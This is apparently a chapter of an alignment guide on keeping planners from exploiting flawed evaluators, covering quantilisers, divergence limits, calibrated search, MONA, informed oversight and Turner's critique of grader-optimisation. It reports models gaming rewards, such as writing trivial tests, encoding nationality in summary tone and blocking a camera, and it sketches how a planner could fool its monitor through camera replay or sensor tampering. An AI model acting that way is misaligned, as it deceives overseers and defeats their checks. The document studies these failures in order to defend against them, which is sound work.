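Suppose one in 10,000 of a guard's plans would bring the ceiling down. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most 1% of the time, even if all such plans score in the top 1%. A planner that always took the highest-scoring plan might pick one every time. But if one plan in 50 were that bad, the quantiliser's limit would exceed 100% and give no protection.

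The real risk can be far below the limit. In the earlier example with a thousand plans, picking at random from those that scored above 60 was the same as quantilising with q of about 0.45. This method chose a harmful plan 0.5% of the time, against a limit of 22%. Always picking the top-scoring plan led to a harmful choice 11% of the time.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. Best-of-100 selection, for example, makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the proposal distribution. On average, it picks a plan at the 99.0th percentile of the proposals, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks one at the 99.5th.

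The guarantee assumes that plans may be much worse than their scores but not much better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it can fail otherwise. Suppose half the guards' plans are worth 100 points more than their scores and the other half 100 points less. The errors average zero, so the guards do no worse on average than their scores suggest, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might pick only from the bad half. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation of the guards has any guarantee. If only hidden benefits can be unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or taking the top score, never from a compromise between them.

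Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, using human demonstrations as the proposals. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and the optimiser learned to lean forward and fall over. Quantilisers beat the optimiser on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions for the guarantee. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, points out that quantilising is worthwhile only if some fairly common plans score much better than the average one.

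The limit can fail when a quantiliser makes repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster needs ten particular steps in a row, and a guard takes each of them one time in ten for innocent reasons. Guards would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chose each step separately might complete it every time, because it can make each step up to ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that the hidden harm is a penalty added at each step, which excludes a disaster that depends on the whole sequence.

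### When the proposals come from a learned imitator

Few designers can sample plans directly from skilled guards, so they usually train a network to imitate people and keep the planner close to that network. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this can fail even if the people being imitated would never do anything harmful.

Suppose guards never open the vault during an alarm, but the imitator was trained on too few alarms and gives opening it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A planner that opens the vault as often as the imitator does has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the guards. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 might open the vault every time.

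Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in new situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that considers every computable hypothesis about how the guards behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis about the guards. A variant of it makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and predicts that the guards will then do whatever maximises the planner's score.
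2. The two agree about everything so far, so no amount of past data favours the original over the variant.
3. If the event and the scoring rule are simple, the variant's program is only slightly longer. With 20 extra bits, it keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight.
4. Once the event happens, the planner can follow the variant. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is then at most about 20 bits (13.9 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier), however long it continues.

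More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Real networks only approximate this imitator. To test whether the argument applies to them, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning while keeping it close to Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviour very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. The result, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic, supports the claim about simple behaviour but does not show that maximising the score is simple enough for the whole argument to apply.

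One proposal is to use an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, so that it doesn't have to assign any probability to actions the person might never take. The ideal version is impossible to compute, so it could not be tested.

### KL and chi-squared limits

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any one plan can become, while a KL limit can still allow an occasional plan with an extreme score. A limit on the chi-squared divergence is stricter about such plans. For each plan, let w be its selection probability divided by its proposal probability. Then

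**χ² = average of (w − 1)² over the proposals**

For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/q − 1. With q = 0.01 it is 99, and the KL divergence is 4.6.

In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the planner's KL divergence shrank as it aimed for rarer, higher scores. But its chi-squared divergence grew, from about 45 when it aimed for scores above 10 to about 4,700 for scores above 1,000, so a limit on chi-squared divergence would stop it from aiming ever higher.

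A chi-squared limit also bounds the evaluator's error. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the proposals, the average size of the error on the selected plans is at most ε√(1 + χ²). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this fact to compare best-of-n selection with a chi-squared penalty. Let true values lie between 0 and 1, and let C measure how much more often an ideal planner chooses its plans than the proposal distribution would. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their limit on how far best-of-n falls short of the ideal is

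**C/n + ε√n**

Adding candidates shrinks the first term, because a good plan is more likely to be among them, but increases the second, because the planner is more likely to find a plan that the evaluator badly overrates. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit reaches its minimum of 0.09 at about 3,400 candidates. With a million candidates it is 1, which gives no protection.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, works as follows.

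1. It draws n candidates and finds a cutoff score.
2. It gives weight zero to candidates below the cutoff. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, at a slope of 1/β.
3. It chooses a candidate at random according to these weights.

With the right β, the shortfall is at most about ε√C, or 0.01 in the example. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall. For a fixed β, adding candidates never pushes the result below the guarantee.

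With a KL penalty, the weights instead rise exponentially with the score. Suppose that β = 0.1, that almost every plan scores 0, and that one rare plan scores 1. The straight-line weights make the rare plan 11 times as likely as before, while the exponential weights make it about 22,000 times as likely.

In the experiments, the benefit depended on the reward model. The table shows how much two methods raised the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school maths problems. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic method used the best β Huang and colleagues found.

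| Reward model, smallest to largest | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences across the tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. An ideal planner then picks evenly among the right answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also close to optimal in that case.

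In Bakshi and Bose's simulated robot tasks, changing the shape of the weights had little effect by itself. Under hard search, switching from exponential to linear weights raised the true return from 262 to 364 on the cheetah task but lowered it from 504 to 480 on the drawer task. The two kinds of weights gave similar results when the planner moved the same distance from the proposals, so linear weights seem to help mainly by keeping the planner closer to them.

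### How much gain a planner can guarantee

How far a planner can safely move depends on how wrong its evaluator is about the proposals. Bakshi and Bose work out the limit exactly. Let s = √χ² be the distance moved, and let the *error spread* be the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors across the proposals. An error that is the same for every proposal does not count, because it changes no ranking. Then

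**guaranteed gain = scored gain − error spread × s**

Both gains are measured against picking a proposal at random. The proof takes three lines.

1. The scored gain is the average of (w − 1) × score over the proposals, and the true gain is the average of (w − 1) × true value.
2. Their difference is the average of (w − 1) × error. Subtracting the mean error changes nothing, since w − 1 averages zero.
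3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, here s and the error spread.

No better guarantee is possible if the designer knows only the error spread, because the errors might be largest on the plans the planner favours.

The same inequality applied to the scores shows that the scored gain is at most s × the standard deviation of the scores. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, the guaranteed gain over a random proposal cannot be above zero, however the plans are selected.

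Suppose the vault's planner has a hundred plans whose scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last three columns give the guaranteed gain for different error spreads.

| Picks at random from | Distance s | Scored gain | Error spread 2 | Error spread 5 | Error spread 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top plan only | 9.95 | 25.0 | 5.1 | −24.7 | −74.5 |
| Top 10 | 3.00 | 17.5 | **11.5** | 2.5 | −12.5 |
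| Top 25 | 1.73 | 12.7 | 9.2 | **4.0** | −4.6 |
| Top 50 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

As the evaluator gets worse, the planner should choose from a wider group. With an error spread of 10, it should not select at all. Straight-line weights do better than equal ones. With an error spread of 5, the best straight-line weights guarantee about 5.3 points. Bakshi and Bose prove that weights of this shape are always the best choice, and that their strength is right when s/η equals the error spread, where η is the slope of the weights.

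Always choosing the top-scoring plan becomes harder to justify as the search grows. With 10,000 plans, the top score is about 38.5 points above average, but s is 100, so even an error spread of 2 reduces the guarantee to 38.5 − 2 × 100 = −161.5.

Ordinary errors do less damage than these worst cases. Bakshi and Bose compared the cautious rule with hard search at 2,042 moments in their robot tasks, giving the rule the true error spread. The cautious rule never did worse than a random proposal, and it gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average, depending on the setting. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but its worst loss in each setting was between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that plans at every step has many chances to incur such a loss.

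Two other papers propose similar tests for the predictor. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) takes a world model's prediction of the planner's gain over each fixed action and subtracts an allowance for the model's error and for plans unlike its training data. It certifies the model if no fixed action is estimated to beat the planner by more than a chosen tolerance. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) certifies a new behaviour only if it beats a reference behaviour in every one of a set of plausible worlds. A behaviour that fails this test may still be harmless. The paper also shows that a tiny forecast error can reverse the ranking of two actions, so designers have to compare the error with the size of one action's advantage over the other.

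### Calibrating on the planner's own proposals

The guarantee is useful only if designers know the spread of the errors. An ensemble's disagreement can badly understate that spread, as the robot experiments showed. Bakshi and Bose instead estimate the spread from a small test.

1. They take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and rank each pair by true return.
2. They measure the share c of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order.
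3. They convert this share into a correlation, ρ = sin(π(c − ½)). If the scorer gets 75 pairs right, ρ is 0.71.
4. At each step, the planner takes the error spread to be √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of its scores, and searches only as hard as the theorem allows. If ρ is zero or less, it averages its proposals without selecting.

The table gives the true return and, for the robot-arm tasks, the number of successful runs. The calibrated results cover five separate sets of 100 pairs.

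| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Hard search | Calibrated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, synthetic | 898 (10 of 10) | 504 (11 of 20) | 840 (50 of 50) |
| Drawer, human | 898 (10 of 10) | 216 (0 of 20) | 852 (50 of 50) |
| Plate, synthetic | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 436 (15 of 20) | 959 (50 of 50) |
| Cheetah, crowd | 412 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 356 | 539 |

The rule avoided almost all of the damage on the drawer and plate tasks, but it did not beat the cloned policy there. With the human drawer labels, the planner correctly stopped selecting for every set of pairs. Where search helps, the rule's caution reduces performance. On the window-opening task it gave up some of the gain from search, and on the cheetah a different automatic setting reached 521.

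The rankings in these tests came from the simulator's true reward, which a robot outside a simulator would not have, so Bakshi and Bose also ranked 100 drawer pairs themselves. When the author whose labels had trained the scorer did the ranking, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the planner opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs (574). With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and succeeded every time (845).

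If the ranker and the scorer make the same mistake, they agree, so the test cannot detect it. Independent mistakes by the ranker lower the agreement and make the planner more cautious. Both authors also called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the pairs they did rank were probably the easy ones, which made the scorer look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first author's result to 822, with ten successes out of ten, so an independent ranker is not the only remedy.

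If a vault owner ranked plans by watching their forecast videos, she would have the same blind spots as a reporter trained on her ratings, so her rankings would not expose the photograph plan or the gate plan. To catch either plan, she would need to know what really happens when the vault carries it out.

### Labelling where the planner goes

More labels can correct the scorer itself if they cover the plans the planner favours. Bakshi and Bose tested this on the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels. They trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, let a planner use it, and used the other 250 labels for pairs from that planner's episodes. They then retrained the scorer on all 500.

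Hard search with the new scorer achieved a return of 834 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 504 and 11 of 20 when all 500 labels came from ordinary data. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among five such scorers raised the return to 975 and opened the drawer in all ten runs, which was better than the cloned policy and about as good as using 2,000 ordinary labels. The result agrees with the earlier finding that refitting a verifier on the candidates it scored highest corrects many of its errors, but it comes from a single task.

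To achieve this gain in the real world, someone has to carry out the planner's overrated plans, or simulate them accurately, before labelling them. Carrying out the photograph plan with a real thief, for example, would mean losing the diamond.

### Shortening the planner's horizon

Developers can also limit a planner by limiting how far ahead its rewards reach. This matters most when they train it on scores that arrive after it has acted, because an early action can then earn a reward by corrupting a later score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing that reward.

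Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the total of all later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

**immediate reward + approval**

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help. Suppose the vault turns its camera slightly on Monday so that it can fake a picture on Tuesday. Ordinary training would reward Monday's action for Tuesday's high score. MONA would reward it based only on the overseer's judgement on Monday.

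Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so it earned high rewards for poor code. With MONA it earned lower rewards, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.
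- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.
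- **Pushing blocks.** A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one block and then push both in. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In the block task, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the cheating. This limit is meant to prevent cheating, whereas the safe horizon for world models described earlier keeps forecasting errors from building up.

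The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed loan model, the first model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because the second model responded to the summaries' tone.

MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers without solving the problem. A model can also win approval by misleading the overseer about one action. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. If a whole sequence of the vault's actuator commands counts as one step and the overseer judges it by the forecast video, the photograph plan still gets full approval.

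The method also gives up good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers therefore advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose exploits people could mostly still detect and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can no longer check.

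## When the planner is itself a learned agent

Many planners are trained networks that learn what kinds of plans score well, unlike a planner that draws plans at random and keeps the top scorer. While learning this, a trained planner can also pick up information that its evaluator lacks.

Suppose one sequence of 20 actuator commands makes the vault's camera replay an old recording, and the planner can choose from ten commands at each step. The predictor has learned that a steady picture of the diamond follows commands of this kind, but not that the picture is a recording. A search of a million random sequences would have about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of including it. A trained planner that had learned how the camera works might propose the sequence on the first try.

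Limits on search, such as quantilising, give little protection here, because this planner is already likely to propose the harmful plan.

### What the planner knows and the predictor does not

The planner has information about how and why it chose its actions, while the predictor has only the actions. One participant in the 2022 forum exchange objected to a separate planner because of this advantage.

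The participant compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished text. A writer who copies a chapter from a library of ten million books has to open only one of them, and knows without any effort that the chapter is a copy. A checker who has only the chapter may have to search all ten million, and a little rewording defeats a search for exact matches.

The commenter who asked about Goodhart's curse was thinking of a different planner, which might simply try every action sequence and pick whatever the reporter approved. Such a search has no hidden knowledge, so the plagiarism argument does not apply to it, and only selection favours the overrated plans. The participant's objection applies if a trained planner drafts several plans and the reporter picks one, because the planner's knowledge shapes every draft.

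The forum post that started the exchange gave two examples in which even a perfect direct translator would not reveal a theft. In one, the plan permanently feeds all the sensors whatever they would have shown if the system had done nothing. An efficient predictor could then stop tracking the real diamond and reuse its single "diamond" variable for the diamond in the fake images. The translator's answer would then be that the diamond is safe, regardless of what had happened to the real one.

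The owner could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not safely stop tracking the real diamond.

In the other example, the plan builds a new AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't tell what the new AI will do, but it can tell that the sensors will show nothing unusual, just as a chess amateur playing Magnus Carlsen can predict the result without predicting his moves. The predictor might never represent any tampering, so the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper. The post raises the concern that other plans would need still more indirect questions, and that the owner would have to know them all in advance.

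A critic replied that a system can't use information it doesn't have, so a predictor's lack of information should not lead to a deliberate attack. The author answered that the planner would carry out the attack, and the predictor would have no information about it. By the end of the exchange, the author had concluded that the post was really about systems in which developers can't train or observe the planner. Solving ARC's problem is then not enough. Developers must also either be able to train or observe the planner in every case, or deal with the endless series of questions.

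The author claimed only that an accurate and efficient predictor could take this shortcut, not that predictors are likely to. The possibility alone matters to ARC, which wants a method that works in the worst case.

### Informed oversight

Christiano had already described the more general difficulty of judging the actions of an agent that knows more about them than its overseer does, which he calls the informed oversight problem. Giving the agent and the overseer the same observations does not solve it. Suppose an agent defends a computer network by closing one connection and leaving another open. An overseer with the same logs might not understand why, and so could not tell a clever defence from a gap that helps an attacker.

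People who make a complicated decision themselves usually understand why it should work. They lose that understanding when a powerful search or a trained agent makes the decision for them.

*Informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought process along with its action. In principle, the overseer could then use everything the agent knows, but the overseer would also have to understand how the agent's thinking is organised. *Informed oversight* notes that a method with weaker assumptions would be better.

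In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what makes an overseer good enough. The definition compares a question-answering system, A, with another computation, C, such as a trained planner.

1. A's beliefs are whatever it answers when someone asks it.
2. C may not answer questions, so its beliefs have to come from its behaviour. If a chess program's moves make sense only if a certain line wins for black, the program "believes" that black wins. Any reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs counts.
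3. A *dominates* C if, knowing both sets of beliefs, we would always go with A's.
4. A method for building overseers is *ascription universal* if, for every computation C, it produces an overseer that dominates C.

Step 3 has an exact form. Let E be our own expectation, E_A the expectation according to A, X any bounded quantity, and Φ any simple fact about the beliefs of A and C. Then A dominates C if

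**E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]**

Suppose the overseer gives the diamond a 95% chance of staying in the vault, while the planner's behaviour makes sense only if the chance is 10%. If the overseer dominates the planner, our estimate stays at 95% after we learn both numbers. If the planner's number would lower our estimate at all, the planner might know something the overseer has missed.

A universal overseer would make a planner's choices trustworthy. If we trust the overseer's ratings over everyone else's, and the planner picks one plan over another because the overseer rates it higher, we should expect the chosen plan to be better.

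The formula even removes the optimiser's curse, at least by our own estimates. If Φ is the fact that a particular plan scored higher than all the others, we would expect that plan to be worth its score, as with the posterior means described earlier. The definition is demanding, and no learned evaluator in the experiments so far comes close to meeting it.

The definition only describes what we expect, so an overseer that meets it could still be wrong. Also, if the vault's owner knows something the engineers don't, they might trust an overseer that she would not. Christiano points out that someone who selects from many computations may find one that tricks the overseer. In that case, the overseer has to dominate the whole process, including the selection.

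In Christiano's idealised version, the overseer depends only on how complex C is and gets no information about which computation C is. It would have to consider every line of reasoning the planner could have followed, a search that grows exponentially. In his practical version, the overseer uses C itself as a hint, for example by sharing the weights and activations of C's network during training. Christiano thinks none of his practical suggestions would be universal without further ideas.

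### One network with three heads

The participant who objected to a separate planner proposed, roughly, one large network that does most of the computation in shared layers, with three small output networks, or "heads", branching off from those layers.

- The **predictor** head learns to forecast what the sensors will show.
- The **planner** head learns to choose actions from human feedback.
- The **reporter** head learns to answer questions truthfully, by whatever method solves ARC's problem.

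The hope is that nearly all the relevant knowledge sits in the shared layers, where the reporter can use it. For more certainty, developers could also feed the planner head's activations, weights and outputs into the reporter.

Another commenter objected that a planner head attached to the shared layers would need the actions before it could choose them, because in ARC's design those layers work out the consequences of a list of actions. In reply, the participant suggested letting the list vary in length. The list starts empty, the planner head adds an action, the shared layers process the longer list, and the planner head adds the next action.

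The table shows what this would achieve if the reporter translated perfectly everything it could read.

| Plan | Part that represents the danger | Reporter reads only the predictor | Reporter also reads the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Predictor | Reports it | Reports it |
| Camera replay, learned by the planner | Planner | Misses it | Reports it |
| Camera replay, found by blind search | None | Misses it | Misses it |
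| Gate | None | Misses it | Misses it |

The design therefore removes the planner's information advantage but not the effects of selection. If a search loop outside the network tries thousands of sequences and one happens to exploit an error, nothing in the network represents why that sequence scored well. A planner could also combine learning and search by proposing plans from what it has learned and then picking the one with the highest score.

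A reporter with access to the planner's knowledge may still not report it. A human simulator, for example, could share every layer with the planner and fail to report the danger. Sharing layers may also create a new problem, because if feedback on the planner's actions adjusts the shared layers too, training could favour representations of plans that the reporter misreads. The forum exchange included no experiments on any of this.

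### An agent that values the verdict

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has a more basic objection to these designs. In a series of 2022 essays, he argued that designers should not build agents that aim for a high evaluation, however good the evaluator is. He calls the evaluator a "grader" and the pattern "grader-optimization".

The term covers only agents that mainly or solely pursue the evaluator's output. It applies to someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as the most fun, but not to someone who thinks of five outings, rates each for fun and picks the best. Turner also does not use it for agents that break into their evaluator, or for developers who reward an agent during training.

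He illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. If she could choose what he wants, she might make him want to do what she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. This "evaluation-child" has a mental model of his mother and picks the plan that the model rates highest.

At first he studies. As he gets smarter, he notices that his mother rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near his gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher. Eventually he works out that his model of her gives a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to a plan in which he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head to 63 degrees. He is still pursuing exactly the aim she gave him, although this plan has nothing to do with schoolwork.

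By the same reasoning, a vault planner that valued the reporter's verdict would have no reason to prefer a safe diamond to a replayed recording of one. Turner's list of designs to abandon includes an AI that aims to have a superintelligent direct reporter say that the diamond is in the room. He thinks such an agent would not be a good idea even if ARC's problem were solved.

He adds that the difficulty does not seem to depend on the goal, since finding an evaluator that a superintelligent planner could not exploit looks about as hard for planting flowers or petting dogs as for human values in general. He takes this as a sign that the fault lies in the design. He also cites a principle from Arbital against building systems whose parts work against each other, such as a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Here, the planner searches for flaws in the evaluator, and the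 evaluator has to withstand that search.

Turner estimated a roughly 95% chance that developers will fail to train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the planner. He allowed for trivial exceptions, such as an evaluator that gives full marks to one exactly specified plan and zero to everything else. His claim is about plans that the designers could not have written down themselves.

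The experiments described earlier partly support this, since planners that searched hard often exploited learned evaluators, but better evaluators sometimes withstood the search. Those planners mostly searched without any understanding of the evaluator, so we can infer little from the results about an agent that studies its evaluator to fool it.

### An agent that values the diamond

Turner's alternative is "value-child", whose mother makes him care about working hard and behaving well, with no reference to her opinion. On his first day back at school, value-child's friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him during maths and that he will learn less, so he finds an excuse to leave. He compares possible actions while deciding, but he isn't aiming for a high rating.

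Evaluation-child would want the highest-rated plan imaginable more than anything, but value-child would have no strong wish for it, because he has probably misjudged whichever plan gets the highest possible rating.

In Turner's account, a value is a large collection of learned influences on decisions, which he calls "shards". A person who values candy might have thousands of them, such as a tendency to look for candy when hungry or to salivate on hearing the word. If one of these disappeared, the person would still value candy. But when a planner searches heavily for plans that its evaluator rates highly, a single badly overrated plan can decide the outcome.

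Turner also expects a capable agent of this kind to avoid fooling itself. Suppose an agent that values diamonds is deciding what to think about next. It could work on better ways of making diamonds, or it could imagine a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the imagined superintelligence persuades it that imagining superintelligences produces diamonds. The agent can predict that the second option leads to fewer diamonds, so it chooses the first. An agent that instead valued a high evaluation of its plans would want to be persuaded, because that would raise the evaluation.

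As a way to build such an agent, Turner suggests starting with a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. He also sketches how it might plan:

1. It starts with a plan to do nothing.
2. It generates five possible changes to the plan.
3. It predicts the consequences of each change, and adopts the first one that its diamond value favours.
4. It repeats this until no change helps, and then carries out the plan.

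He says that the sketch leaves a lot out. Mechanically, it is still a search that compares learned scores, and a hundred rounds could involve up to 500 candidate changes. Any protection has to come from how the agent chooses which changes to consider, and the sketch does not show how it would choose well.

One correspondent imagined value-child reading about neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that value-child could make fatal mistakes like this, but pointed out that value-child was not looking for a way to fool himself. The gate plan is the same kind of mistake, since an agent that truly valued the diamond would still drop the gate if its predictor wrongly forecast that the gate would hold.

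Different values in the same agent may also work against each other. In Turner's example, a desire for luxury produces a plan to buy a golden laptop, framed as helping the economy so that the agent's altruism will favour it too. He expects sufficiently smart agents to settle such conflicts internally.

### Values can be wrong too

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that Turner had compared a flawed evaluator with flawless values. He argued that any capable AI selects its plans strongly for something, and that if people give it wrong information about what is good, it will select for something slightly different. The result may be an agent that tricks its evaluator, if it was aiming at evaluations, or one that has the wrong values, if its values were instilled.

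The mother might end up with "almost-value-child", who values difficult work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it, teaching the agent to want pictures. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, which works well until it discovers how to fill the universe with quartz.

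Turner answered that values do not have to be exact. Two people who are fanatical about diamonds might prefer different colours, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an agent that valued evaluations of diamonds would not. Shah replied that this covers values with a piece missing, whereas he was worried about values that point at the wrong thing, which the agent would pursue with all its ability. He added that evaluators do not have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit their errors.

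One of Turner's defenders compared the designs by counting their requirements. The design that aims at evaluations needs an evaluator that the agent can't exploit and an agent that pursues high evaluations from it, while the design with instilled values needs only an agent with the right values. Shah thinks the difficulty of each requirement matters more than the number of requirements. If each of the two requirements had an independent 10% chance of failing, the first design would fail 19% of the time, which is better than a design with a single requirement that fails 30% of the time.

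Timing is a more substantial difference. The mother of value-child has to judge his behaviour correctly only while she is instilling his values, whereas the evaluator has to withstand every plan the agent ever devises, including those it devises after becoming much smarter. Shah doubted that this difference is decisive. People who could edit their own brains might well destroy themselves, so an agent with good values would also need great care as it grew more capable. And a good evaluator could reject any plan that made the agent smarter without improving the evaluator to match.

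The advantage in timing also depends on the trainer judging the agent's behaviour correctly during training. If the agent puts a picture in front of the camera and the trainer rewards it, the agent learns the wrong value. Shah therefore thinks developers need to solve informed oversight for either design. They need the solution during training if they instil values, and for as long as the agent runs if they use an evaluator.

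Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that Turner had hidden the conflict without removing it. An agent that directly values diamonds has its own idea of what a diamond is. When it finds an ingenious way to make more of what it counts as diamonds, its programmer may consider that an exploit. Turner later attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022, he added the note that limits "grader optimization" to agents that mainly or only pursue the evaluator's output.

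Turner used another family example to answer the broader charge that an agent with slightly wrong values is also searching for errors. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child is not searching for ways their tastes differ. He granted that an agent that valued only paperclips would be dangerous, but attributed the danger to its goals rather than to the optimiser's curse.

### Few plans are not always safe plans

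Turner says he usually considers at most three plans, which is very different from searching all possible plans. Shah replies that considering so few does not make the plans safe, because something had to generate them. A trained planner that has learned the camera trick could include it among the three it considers.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, pointed out that people consider only a few options at a time, yet regularly join cults or adopt destructive ideologies, including ones they invented themselves. Turner answered that in most of these cases, other people had shaped the ideas to win converts. But he said the examples made him think dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed.

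Dai then asked how much searching a capable AI would have to do. To match a whole society's abilities, it might have to explore as many ideas as a society does. Suppose an agent considers three plans for each decision, and one plan in 100,000 is badly overrated. Over a million decisions, it would consider three million plans, about 30 of them badly overrated.

Turner replies that a reflective agent steers away from such plans, whereas an agent that values evaluations steers towards them. That could make a large difference to the total. But an agent can steer away only from errors it can foresee, and the system had no way of recognising the errors that ruined the robot plans and the gate plan.

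### Judging the search itself

Some commenters thought a good evaluator could protect itself. Turner had imagined one made of enhanced people who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan. He argued that some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them return a huge score. Dai replied that before looking at the plan, he would spend 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers, and he would return an error if he still wasn't sure he could judge the plan safely. Turner answered that this fails unless the whole procedure is robust to every possible plan.

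Vivek Hebbar suggested that an agent could use its evaluator to score the search itself, treating "search all plans and carry out the one with the highest score" as one of its options. If the evaluator accounts for its own weaknesses, it predicts that the winner would be an overrated plan and gives this option a low score. In the earlier example with ninety familiar plans and ten exotic ones, an accurate forecast would value the full search at about −0.7 and a search of only the familiar plans at 1.

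Turner liked the suggestion as a description of someone who cares about their family but knows that their judgment is unreliable. He disagreed with Hebbar's account of the evaluator as an approximation to some ideal standard that the agent is loyal to, because he does not think that people have such a standard apart from their many particular values.

The suggestion works only for an agent that evaluates its methods before using them. A fixed loop that always carries out the top-scoring plan has no step for deciding whether to run. The agent must also value real results, because one that valued only the score would favour a search that produced an overrated plan.

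Shah questioned whether reflection favours either design. Suppose an agent that values diamonds finds a cheaper process that adds some impurities. It runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% matters, so it has to work out whether the impure stones still count as diamonds. It also has to keep its search for efficiency from distorting its concept of a diamond. Turner distinguished this agent, which wants to avoid mistakes, from an agent that values high evaluations and so seeks mistakes out. Shah replied that when an agent truly values evaluations, getting a high one is not a mistake by its own standards, only by those of the people who built it for another purpose.

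### Is planning too useful to give up?

Another critic read Turner's advice as a refusal to build any AI that searches for high-scoring plans. That would work if such planning turned out not to be very useful, or if everyone agreed to avoid it. Otherwise, someone has to find a way to get its benefits safely. Dai similarly expected that if one developer's AI always looks for the best-scoring plan and another's does not, the second would lose a fair contest.

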